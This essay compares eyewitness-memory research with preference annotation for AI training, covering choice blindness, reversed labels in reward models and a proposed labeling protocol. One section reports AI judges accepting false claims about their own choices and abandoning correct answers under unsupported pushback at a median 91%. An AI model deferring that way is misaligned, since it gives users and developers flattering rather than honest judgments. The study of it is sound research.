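*Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) recommends against repeating an identification procedure with the same witness and suspect, including in the courtroom. The first lineup leaves the witness with a memory of every face in it. When the witness sees the suspect's face again, it is familiar from the lineup, whether or not the witness also remembers it from the crime, and the witness may not be able to tell which memory makes it familiar. This can happen even if the suspect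 is innocent and the police ran both tests perfectly.

A small gain in familiarity can make a mistaken identification much more likely. By the estimate in the last section, witnesses would accept an innocent person shown alone about 8% of the time. If seeing his face in an earlier lineup raised the average match by half a standard deviation, they would accept him 18% of the time.

The Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* describes the case of Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death for murder. The main witness did not pick him at the first lineup but confidently identified him at trial. Wixted and colleagues argue that her first response is evidence of his innocence.

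Besides being swayed by familiarity, witnesses may want to be consistent, or may guess that the police suspect the one person who appears in both lineups. In *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, Lin, Strube and Roediger (2019) tried to remove both this hint and the suspect's advantage in familiarity by showing the same six faces both times. In two experiments, 1,474 people watched a film of a theft and saw the lineup twice, one to five days apart. The share who picked someone rose from 59% to 71% in one experiment and from 67% to 79% in the other, but correct identifications did not increase.

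About two thirds of the people who had picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup repeated their mistake. When the culprit was present, those who had picked someone repeated their choice 75% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. Some of these choices were also mistakes, because the person had picked a filler, but the small difference between the two kinds of lineup still suggests that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

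### Asking an annotator twice

A company repeats an item to measure the annotator's test–retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions, whereas a detective repeats a lineup to get stronger evidence for the first answer. The annotator sees the item both times, so they can judge it afresh instead of relying on a memory that the first test has changed.

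Low agreement between an annotator's two judgments of the same pairs shows that the annotator was guessing, careless or undecided at least once. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the annotator may have remembered the first answers. Suppose an annotator picks the favoured answer in each pair 70% of the time. Two independent judgments will agree 0.70² + 0.30² = 58% of the time. If the annotator remembers and repeats the first answer for 40% of the pairs, agreement rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.58 = 75%. A company that doesn't allow for memory would conclude that the annotator picks the favoured answer 85% of the time.

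To reduce this problem, the company can leave several days and many other items between the two judgments, as the study with personal details did when it found 68% agreement. It can also swap the sides, so that remembering "I chose the left one" doesn't help. If pairs repeated after an hour produce much higher agreement than pairs repeated after a week, memory is a likely reason, although some people may have changed their minds.

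The company should also repeat the whole pair. If it shows an old answer beside a new one, the annotator is like a witness who sees the same suspect among new fillers, and the familiar answer might seem better or clearer than it is. This is an inference from lineups, but the risk is easy to avoid.

### Defending the wrong face

Repeating a question tests whether people make the same choice again. Psychologists have also tested whether people notice when someone swaps what they chose for the alternative. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick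 to give them the photograph of the other woman instead.

People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. It was as common with dissimilar faces as with similar ones, and unlimited time to choose improved detection only a little.

People explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some gave a reason that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, such as by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. So a person can miss a swap and still remember something about the original choice.

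### When the record names another suspect

A mistake in a police record can have the same effect as the card trick. *‘This Is the Person You Selected’* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes the case of Bernard Maughan, in which a witness said he thought the culprit was number six. The officer wrote down number seven, who was the suspect, and read the statement back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor who was present objected. The defendant's solicitor noticed the error on the tapes only two years later, while preparing an appeal.

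In an earlier field study by the same researchers, two experimenters posed as tourists and talked to pedestrians, who then tried to pick each of them out of a lineup. When the researchers swapped one of the choices, 68% of the pedestrians did not point out the swap right away, and 40% still had not noticed it by the end.

In the five laboratory experiments in the 2014 paper, the rate of missed swaps varied widely with the task. When people picked faces they had seen in a film and saw the swapped choice immediately, they missed 32–35% of the swaps at first and at most 6% by the end. When they saw the swapped choice 48 hours later, they missed 68% at first and 39% by the end.

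Only 27% of the 34 people who chose the most sympathetic person in a film missed the swap, although Sagana and colleagues had expected people to miss more swaps when giving an opinion than when identifying a face. Few had chosen the perpetrator, and many seem to have chosen someone for being a victim or a bystander. A clear reason for a choice probably makes a swap easier to notice, which may be why these people noticed it much more often than those who compared the attractiveness of strangers.

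Telling witnesses that errors can happen does not seem to help much. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 people four films and, two days later, asked them to justify their choices as if to a judge. Two of each person's four choices had been replaced by another face. People detected 19% of these swaps at once and 61% by the end, but most of the later detections came after a questionnaire suggested there might have been swaps. Warnings did not raise the total, although people warned beforehand reported swaps sooner than those warned afterwards.

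People who had identified someone correctly, or had correctly rejected the lineup, were more likely to detect a swap. Average confidence fell from 69% to 44% after a swap, but only from 71% to 66% when the record was right. Some of the larger drop came from people who had noticed the swap, but a sudden loss of confidence could still be a useful sign that a record is wrong.

### 200 swaps in an annotation task

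Wu (2026) applied the method to preference pairs in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited through the research website Prolific each judged 20 pairs of short AI answers from Anthropic's public preference data. They read the two answers side by side and clicked the better one. For half the pairs, Wu showed them one answer by itself on the next page, under a heading that described it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. For four of these ten pairs, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

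People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu used AI models to compare each justification with the two answers, then checked their classifications by hand:

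| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said that the answer was not the one selected | 18 | 9% |
| The answer originally selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Among justifications specific enough to trace to one answer, more described the answer the person had chosen than the one on the screen. The people who wrote them probably remembered why they had made their choice. They may not have reread the answer on the screen, since the page labeled it as the one they had just picked. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had not reported any swap described the manipulation.

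### What a missed swap proves

The 91% does not estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation the company records the first click and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu's page also gave people little help in noticing the swap. It showed the rejected answer without its A or B label or the other answer beside it. Many annotation forms keep both answers on the screen and never ask for a written reason. Professional annotators who know the material might notice more swaps than these 50 people did.

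Missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed each person some of their ratings again, with three of them changed by three points. People noticed 107 of the 264 changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals.

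People who had missed a change recalled the exact original rating 43% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating in only about 3% of all altered cases. Some may have rated the faces again instead of remembering, but if so, their opinions had stayed much the same. So people often kept their original judgment, even though they had just defended a different one.

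The original judgment isn't always preserved. In the same experiment, altered ratings shifted people's recollections slightly towards the false number. The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* describes a study in which witnesses read an altered report of their own answers and later gave answers closer to the false ones. So a company that shows annotators their earlier labels may lead them to agree with any labels it recorded wrongly.

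To find out whether Wu's participants had stable preferences, someone would need to show them the same pairs again without suggesting an answer. Wu lists this among the experiments still to do. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which hints that many of the pairs were close. But people with stable views can also disagree with each other.

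### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other answer

Replacing people with AI judges changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs of answers and explain their choices, then calmly congratulated each model on preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

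The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first choice and the reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu allowed only a choice without reasons in the first reply, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still detected almost every false statement, perhaps by rereading the two answers.

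Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91%. Some of the new answers may have been better, since a second opinion is a reason to look again, but the message contained no argument. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. A company using AI judges can avoid both problems by recording the first answer and not sending a follow-up.

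### Training on reversed labels

Labels can also go wrong after the annotator has finished. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and it took months for anyone to find the error by inspecting the data.

To see what such errors do, Wu reversed some of the labels in 160,800 preference pairs and trained two small reward models on the result. Each model's margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, averaged over a separate set of test pairs. The margin halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on the test pairs barely moved until the errors were very common. These are the figures for the smaller model:

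| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The first row shows that accuracy can stay nearly the same while many choices change. If choices changed on 11% of the pairs and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Most of these were probably close calls that the model could easily score either way.

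The margin shrinks for the same reason as in the earlier example of random misclicks. If 95% of annotators prefer answer A, reversing 16% of the labels at random cuts the margin between the two answers' scores from 2.94 to 1.42. A still scores higher, so accuracy need not fall. The smaller margin therefore matters less if the company only needs to know which answer is better, though other errors can overturn it more easily.

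Wu then tested how this damage affects the choice of answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, which was certain in advance because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. This was also unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores is nearly always above the first one. So a company can't use a reward model's own rising scores as evidence that the model works.

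Which labels were wrong also mattered. Both reward models lost nearly all of their signal when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, but kept most of it when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Since AI judges also accepted false statements about weak preferences more readily, Wu concludes that errors may be most common in the pairs where they do the most harm.

Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, but an annotator with no preference would pick each answer about half the time. If annotators guessed on 30% of the pairs, only about 15% of all labels would be reversed. Labels on close pairs would be as bad as Wu's only if something consistently pushed annotators towards the worse answer.

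### Labels that express no preference

A reversed label is an error because there was a correct label. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that some labels express no preference. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political question again. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, a response known as a non-attitude.

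Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form from whatever comes to mind as they answer. Someone may choose one option over another but give the rejected one a higher rating, because choosing and rating draw attention to different things. Such a judgment carries some information, but a slightly different question might have produced a different one. A third group of labels results from a confusing form or careless reading. The rest reflect genuine preferences, though some are still unsettled.

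Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all four in two datasets with ratings on a scale of up to 100. In PRISM, people rated answers from AI models, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers searched for cases in which one person had rated very similar items, and counted a case as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

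In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model. The researchers sorted these by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Careless reading or a confusing task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
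| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the 44 cases in the table, which were all included because they were inconsistent. It therefore doesn't show how common inconsistency or non-attitudes are among preference labels in general. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of which subjects people could have preferences about. They called all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But the person who rated the greeting might have misused the scale, or compared the reply with different alternatives each time.

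The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, which 100 people rated. In three pairs, the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so the total of 240 includes some differences that were correct.

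### Are inconsistent annotators wrong?

For 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency rather than averaging out.

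Alternatively, consistent annotators may seem strict because of the rating scale. A person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

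One objection they consider to their wider argument is that the inconsistent annotators were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that the type of content affects how they arise. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, though a person can pass a check and still skim the next answer. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators, so a company could not screen out the inconsistent ones in advance.

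Another objection is that statistical models can already handle noisy labels, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that no single correction suits every case. They say a company should drop a label that expresses nothing, repair a form that confuses people, and keep a weak preference but treat it as weak. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a preference worth learning.

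The harm from non-attitudes depends on how annotators choose when they have no real preference. Suppose 70% of annotators have a real preference about a pair, and 60% of those prefer answer A. If the others flip a coin, A gets 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 57% of the choices and still wins. If the others all pick B because it is longer, A gets only 42%, and the reward model would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

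Ghafouri and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how common the problem is or how it affects finished models. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train more on answers that a program can check, but they expect people to keep judging what is safe or acceptable. To limit cost, they suggest repeating only a small share of items. With 1,000 repeated pairs and 68% agreement, the margin of error is about three percentage points if the pairs are independent. For a single annotator with 20 repeated pairs, it is about 20 points, so a company can measure agreement across a project well before it has enough data to judge one annotator fairly.

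Repeating items can't reveal whether annotators understand the question the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet each can still answer consistently. To discover this, the company has to ask them what they thought the word meant, or look for groups of annotators who differ in the same way across many items.

### A fact that the answer can match

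A witness who remembers nothing and guesses is still right or wrong, because a particular person committed the crime. Jennifer Thompson's certainty about Ronald Cotton grew with each procedure, but DNA could show that she was mistaken. Even Bernard Maughan's case had two facts to check: which number the witness had said and who had committed the crime.

The annotator who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no opinion of it. If so, the average of 53 doesn't estimate anything the annotator thought. A better rating form could let the annotator report having no opinion, but it couldn't recover a true rating.

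When people construct a preference as they answer, the rating form helps produce their judgment. They may rate the reply about Kanye West highly if the form first asks whether it was balanced, and poorly if the form first asks whether it answered the question. Neither rating is a mistake in the way that picking an innocent man is. People had no rating in mind beforehand that a neutral question could reveal, so the company has to decide which quality it wants them to judge and tell them.

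A judgment formed on the spot can still have value. Someone who has never thought about how a model should discuss a public figure may reach a sensible view after reading two replies carefully. Under Coyne's authority model, that view could count because the person was asked to decide. But the company would then want to know whether the person would keep that view after having time to think, or if the replies appeared in the other order.

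When the question is factual, however, the same inconsistency shows that at least one label is wrong. An annotator who calls a dose of medicine safe on Monday and dangerous on Thursday has no settled belief about it, but the dose is still one or the other, and a pharmacist could find out which.

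## What would an annotation task built on lineup rules look like?

Rules made for witnesses should suit factual questions best, because labels on those questions, like identifications, can be factually wrong. In 2020 a committee of the American Psychology-Law Society published nine recommendations for identification procedures. Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* that four of them, on fillers, instructions, blind administration and confidence statements, date from 1998. The annotation column below adapts the rules to labeling, and nobody appears to have tested the whole set on annotators.

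| Recommendation for police | Counterpart in annotation |
|---|---|
| Interview the witness before the lineup | Ask what the annotator knows about the subject before showing the answers |
| Have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup | Know why each item was chosen, and how common errors are among items chosen that way |
| Use an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is | Hide which model wrote each answer |
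| Choose fillers who don't make the suspect stand out | Use gold questions that look like ordinary items |
| Say that the culprit may be absent | Say that both answers may be right or both wrong, and provide buttons for this |
| Record confidence at once | Ask for confidence straight after the choice |
| Video the whole procedure | Log everything the annotator saw and did |
| Don't repeat the test with the same witness and suspect | Keep the first label, and repeat items only to measure consistency |
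| Avoid showups where a lineup is possible | Don't ask annotators just to confirm one suggested label |

The rule against showups is disputed. Amendola and colleagues think there is little evidence that showups are as suggestive as critics say. They cite an experiment by Key and others in which the quickest and most confident witnesses were as accurate at showups as at fair lineups, but less accurate at biased lineups. By analogy, asking "Is this label right?" may do less harm than offering a list in which only the suggested label is plausible.

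### Which items to send for judgment

The police sometimes put people in lineups with no evidence against them, and reformers disagree about how much evidence to require. The American Law Institute's draft principles call for a "strong basis" to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The psychologists' committee asks for evidence-based suspicion, which is less strict. The weakest proposal is reasonable suspicion, an existing legal standard. In *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure*, McCoy and Katzman (2021) prefer the committee's version and point out that without a standard, nobody can review an officer's decision afterwards.

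The amount of evidence matters because it changes the base rate of guilty suspects. *Eyewitness identification* (Wells, Yang and Smalarz, 2015) describes identification as a Bayesian problem, in which the witness's choice updates the police's prior probability that the suspect is guilty. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which witnesses identify 46% of guilty suspects and 3% of innocent ones. For an identified suspect to be 95% likely to be guilty, at least 55% of the suspects shown must be guilty. If witnesses have weaker memories and identify 31% of guilty suspects and 7% of innocent ones, the base rate must be at least 81%.

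The same arithmetic applies when annotators look for errors. Suppose a company has 10,000 factual answers, and a program flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. Of the flagged answers, 40% contain an error, compared with 2% of the rest. Annotators notice 80% of errors and wrongly report one in 10% of correct answers. If they checked everything, the results would be:

| | Flagged answers | Other answers |
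|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Answers with an error | 400 | 180 |
| Real errors reported | 320 | 144 |
| False reports | 60 | 882 |
| Reports that are right | 84% | 14% |

The annotators are equally careful with both groups, but most of the errors they report in the unflagged answers are imaginary. If a second annotator independently checked those reports and the company counted only the errors that both annotators reported, 57% of the counted errors would be real.

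If annotators saw only the flagged answers, they would never judge the 180 of 580 errors that the program misses, which are probably of kinds it can't recognise. Those wrong answers may then reach users. The comparison with lineups fails here, because leaving an innocent person out of a lineup protects them.

The company should therefore also judge a random tenth of the unflagged answers. These 900 answers would contain about 18 errors, which implies 180 in the whole group, though chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 100 to 260. A company can estimate its base rate by having experts check a random sample, but the police have to infer theirs with a statistical model. Cohen and colleagues tested the model on more than 10,000 identification decisions and found that it worked for fair lineups but could fail when the fillers were poor matches.

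The task should mix the two groups in one queue and not tell annotators which is which, since the word "flagged" would suggest there is an error to find. It should also store the reason for choosing each item. In the National Policing Institute survey by Amendola and colleagues, 94% of the agencies that answered the question required officers to document why they had made someone a suspect or included them in a photo array.

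### Recording the whole procedure

Tapes of the lineup let Bernard Maughan's solicitor discover that the police had written down the wrong number. A video can fill gaps in an officer's report and show whether the officer followed the rules. In Amendola and colleagues' survey, 48% of agencies required video for photo arrays, compared with 21% in a similar survey published in 2013.

An annotation form can keep such a record automatically. If the company stores only the winning answer, it cannot investigate a suspicious label later.

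| What to log | What the company can check |
|---|---|
| The exact question and the version of the guidelines | Whether labels changed when the wording did |
| Which answer was on which side, and the item's place in the queue | Position bias and tiredness |
| When the annotator opened the item, opened the source and chose | Whether they had time to read |
| Every suggestion, score or message, and when it appeared | Whether the label was independent |
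| The first answer, the confidence rating and every later change | How far suggestions moved people |
| How the company selected the item | How common errors are in that group |

The log should include messages from project managers and reviewers, because an annotator may learn the expected answer from a chat outside the form. Someone also has to compare a sample of the log with the stored labels. The scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and this comparison might catch a similar mistake in days.

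Response times need more caution. Witnesses who identify someone quickly tend to be more accurate, but in the MultiPref experiment, response times did not help show how strong annotators' preferences were. A quick answer may mean that the pair was easy or that the annotator didn't read it.

Recording can also change how people behave. If annotators think the company will penalise them for changing an answer, they may leave mistakes uncorrected, and they will then look more certain in the log than they were. The company should tell them what it records and should not base pay on speed or on the number of changes.

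### A protocol for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a company has two answers to each of 1,000 factual questions and wants to know which is more accurate. One answer in each pair comes from its current model and the other from a new one. Ten annotators will judge 100 pairs each.

A program finds 800 pairs in which the answers contradict each other on something that can be checked. The company picks the other 200 at random from its remaining pairs to see how often the answers differ in ways the program missed. Each annotator then practises on 20 other pairs, with explanations of the right answers.

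When live work begins, the annotator sees the question alone and says how well they know the subject. The form doesn't ask for their own answer, because they might then favour whichever model agreed with them. The two answers then appear on randomly chosen sides, labelled A and B, without the models' names. Some police agencies have trouble finding an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. Many of those that show paper photographs one at a time put them in folders and shuffle them, so that the officer can't tell which is which. Software can automatically hide which model wrote which answer for every pair.

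The form asks, "Is one of these answers more accurate?" It explains that both may be right or both wrong, links to a source and asks the annotator to ignore length and tone. There are five buttons:

- A is more accurate
- B is more accurate
- Both are right
- Both are wrong
- Cannot tell

After choosing, the annotator says whether they are guessing, fairly sure or very sure. The form saves both responses before it shows anything else.

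Each annotator's queue also contains 12 gold pairs. Six have one right answer, three have two and three have none. In three of the six pairs with one right answer, the right answer is the shorter one. At least a week later, each annotator judges ten of their pairs again with the sides swapped. The company keeps the first label for training and uses the repeat only to measure consistency.

If an annotator is guessing or cannot tell, the pair goes to a second person who doesn't see the first label. Suppose this happens with 200 of 1,000 pairs. The company also gets a second opinion on 100 of the other 800, chosen at random, to check whether a second person agrees with the labels that annotators were surer of.

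After the second annotator has saved every label in the session, the form returns to only the 200 doubtful pairs and shows passages that an AI checker found for them. The annotator may then revise the labels, and the company keeps both versions. The form leaves out the checker's reasoning and verdict, which misled people in the Google DeepMind experiments when the verdict was wrong.

### The cost in extra judgments

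| Addition to the 1,000 first labels | Extra judgments |
|---|---|
| Practice pairs (10 × 20) | 200 |
| Gold pairs (10 × 12) | 120 |
| Repeated pairs (10 × 10) | 100 |
| Second opinions on doubtful pairs | 200 |
| Second opinions on other pairs | 100 |
| Second looks with the AI's passages | 200 |
| Total | 920 |

The protocol nearly doubles the work. At five minutes per judgment, the first labels take 83 hours and the additions another 77, though second looks should be quicker. The proportion of extra work falls in a larger project. With 10,000 pairs and the same ten annotators, the practice, gold and repeated pairs and the random second opinions could stay at 520 judgments in total, while the extra judgments on doubtful pairs would grow to 4,000. The protocol would then add 45% to the work. The company would also need some new gold pairs as its models changed.

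The company could instead spend the money on labeling 920 more pairs, which would be better if the annotators' errors were mostly random.

Much of the protocol needs no extra judgments. Neutral wording, hidden names, random sides, the additional buttons, the confidence rating and the log take only some programming and a few seconds per pair. A company on a tight budget could start with these and add the gold and repeated pairs, for 22% more judgments. If annotators get 80% of the gold pairs right, the 120 judgments of those pairs measure the group's accuracy to within about seven percentage points at best, but twelve per person are far too few to judge an individual's accuracy.

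### A trial of one component

Saving a first answer before showing a suggestion is worth testing, because *WhoSaidIt* used this order without a comparison group. The trial below uses full suggestions, including the AI's verdict, because companies commonly show these.

The company would randomly assign annotators to two groups. One group would see the suggestion together with the pair. The other would save an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the same suggestion, and could then revise. Each annotator would stay in one group for the whole trial so that habits from one version don't carry over to the other.

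Every annotator judges 40 pairs with known answers. The suggestion is right for 30 of them and wrong for ten. The main outcome is how often the final label follows a wrong suggestion. Suppose the company expects this to happen 40% of the time when the suggestion comes first, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

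n = 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)/0.10² = 353

where 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. But ten judgments by one person aren't independent, because some people defer more than others. If the correlation between one annotator's judgments is 0.10, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9, to 671. That takes 68 annotators per group, or 136 people and 5,440 judgments in all.

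The company also has to check that annotators don't start rejecting good suggestions. Only a quarter of the suggestions here are wrong, so following the wrong ones less often would raise overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points. A 3.3-point drop in accuracy on the other three quarters would cancel that gain. If annotators are normally right 88% of the time when the suggestion is right, this trial could reliably detect only a drop of about six points or more. Detecting a 3.3-point drop would take about three times as many annotators. So the trial could show that saving an answer first makes people more independent without showing that it makes their labels more accurate.

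People who answer before seeing the suggestion will also spend longer on each pair, and the extra time may itself help. The company could measure that extra time from the log, then give a third group the suggestion at the start and require them to spend just as long.

Even the smaller trial needs more than five times as many judgments as the project has pairs, so it makes sense only for a company that will collect far more labels or for researchers who publish the result for others to use.

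### How police adopted the reforms

The US Department of Justice published a guide to eyewitness evidence in 1999. Its procedures included warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent and asking them to state their confidence, both of which psychologists still recommend. Most police departments did not adopt the guide's procedures after its release, according to the National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014).

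A survey that Amendola and colleagues published in 2025 suggests much wider adoption. Of the agencies that answered the question, 92% had written policies for photo arrays, compared with 36% in the 2013 survey. Amendola and colleagues collected the answers between July and November 2021, although the National Institute of Justice dates the survey to 2020. Most questions concerned practice in 2019.

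Only 187 of 839 agencies responded (22%), and the 92% figure is based on 73 of them. Agencies with no policy have less to report and may be less likely to reply, though Amendola and colleagues argue that a low response rate need not distort factual answers like these. If agencies with a policy were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 79%. That is still more than double the earlier figure, so the increase is probably real.

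Agencies that have a policy don't always follow the evidence. Among agencies that used photo arrays, 84% collected confidence statements, about the same as in 2013. The share collecting them for showups fell from 85% to 72%. More than half of agencies did not know about the research showing that a witness's initial confidence predicts accuracy, and 37% did not report prohibiting officers from giving witnesses feedback after a photo array.

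The sequential lineup, which shows photographs one at a time, spread further than its evidence justified. In the survey, 61% of agencies used only sequential lineups, 24% only showed the photographs together, and 13% allowed both. By then the evidence no longer favoured sequential lineups, and the 2020 committee recommended neither method. Only 34% of agencies knew about the newer research. Laura Mickes and Scott Gronlund, who co-wrote the survey, had helped produce that research, but the studies that found no difference between the methods don't support a preference for sequential lineups either.

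Early experiments seemed to favour sequential lineups, so the agencies that switched to them had some scientific support. One agency told Amendola and colleagues that it had made fewer positive identifications since switching. By the time researchers stopped relying on the diagnosticity ratio, agencies had already written the procedure into their policies and training. Agencies also rarely got advice from researchers. When they set or changed their rules for photo arrays, 68% consulted prosecutors, 10% consulted a psychologist or social scientist and 4% used the National Research Council's report.

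A company could make the same mistake by adopting a form because it reduces one kind of error, then building its guidelines, software and gold questions around that form. The National Research Council called knowledge of how to improve identifications "imperfect and evolving" after decades of experiments, and researchers have run far fewer experiments on annotators.

The company should hide model names and save first answers for later comparison without waiting for perfect evidence, because both steps are easy to do and to reverse. It should be slower to make one display format compulsory or to require every annotator to answer twice. For each of these rules, it could record the supporting evidence, the result that would change the rule and a date for testing it again. If a rule changes, the company can use the log to find which labels were collected under the old version.
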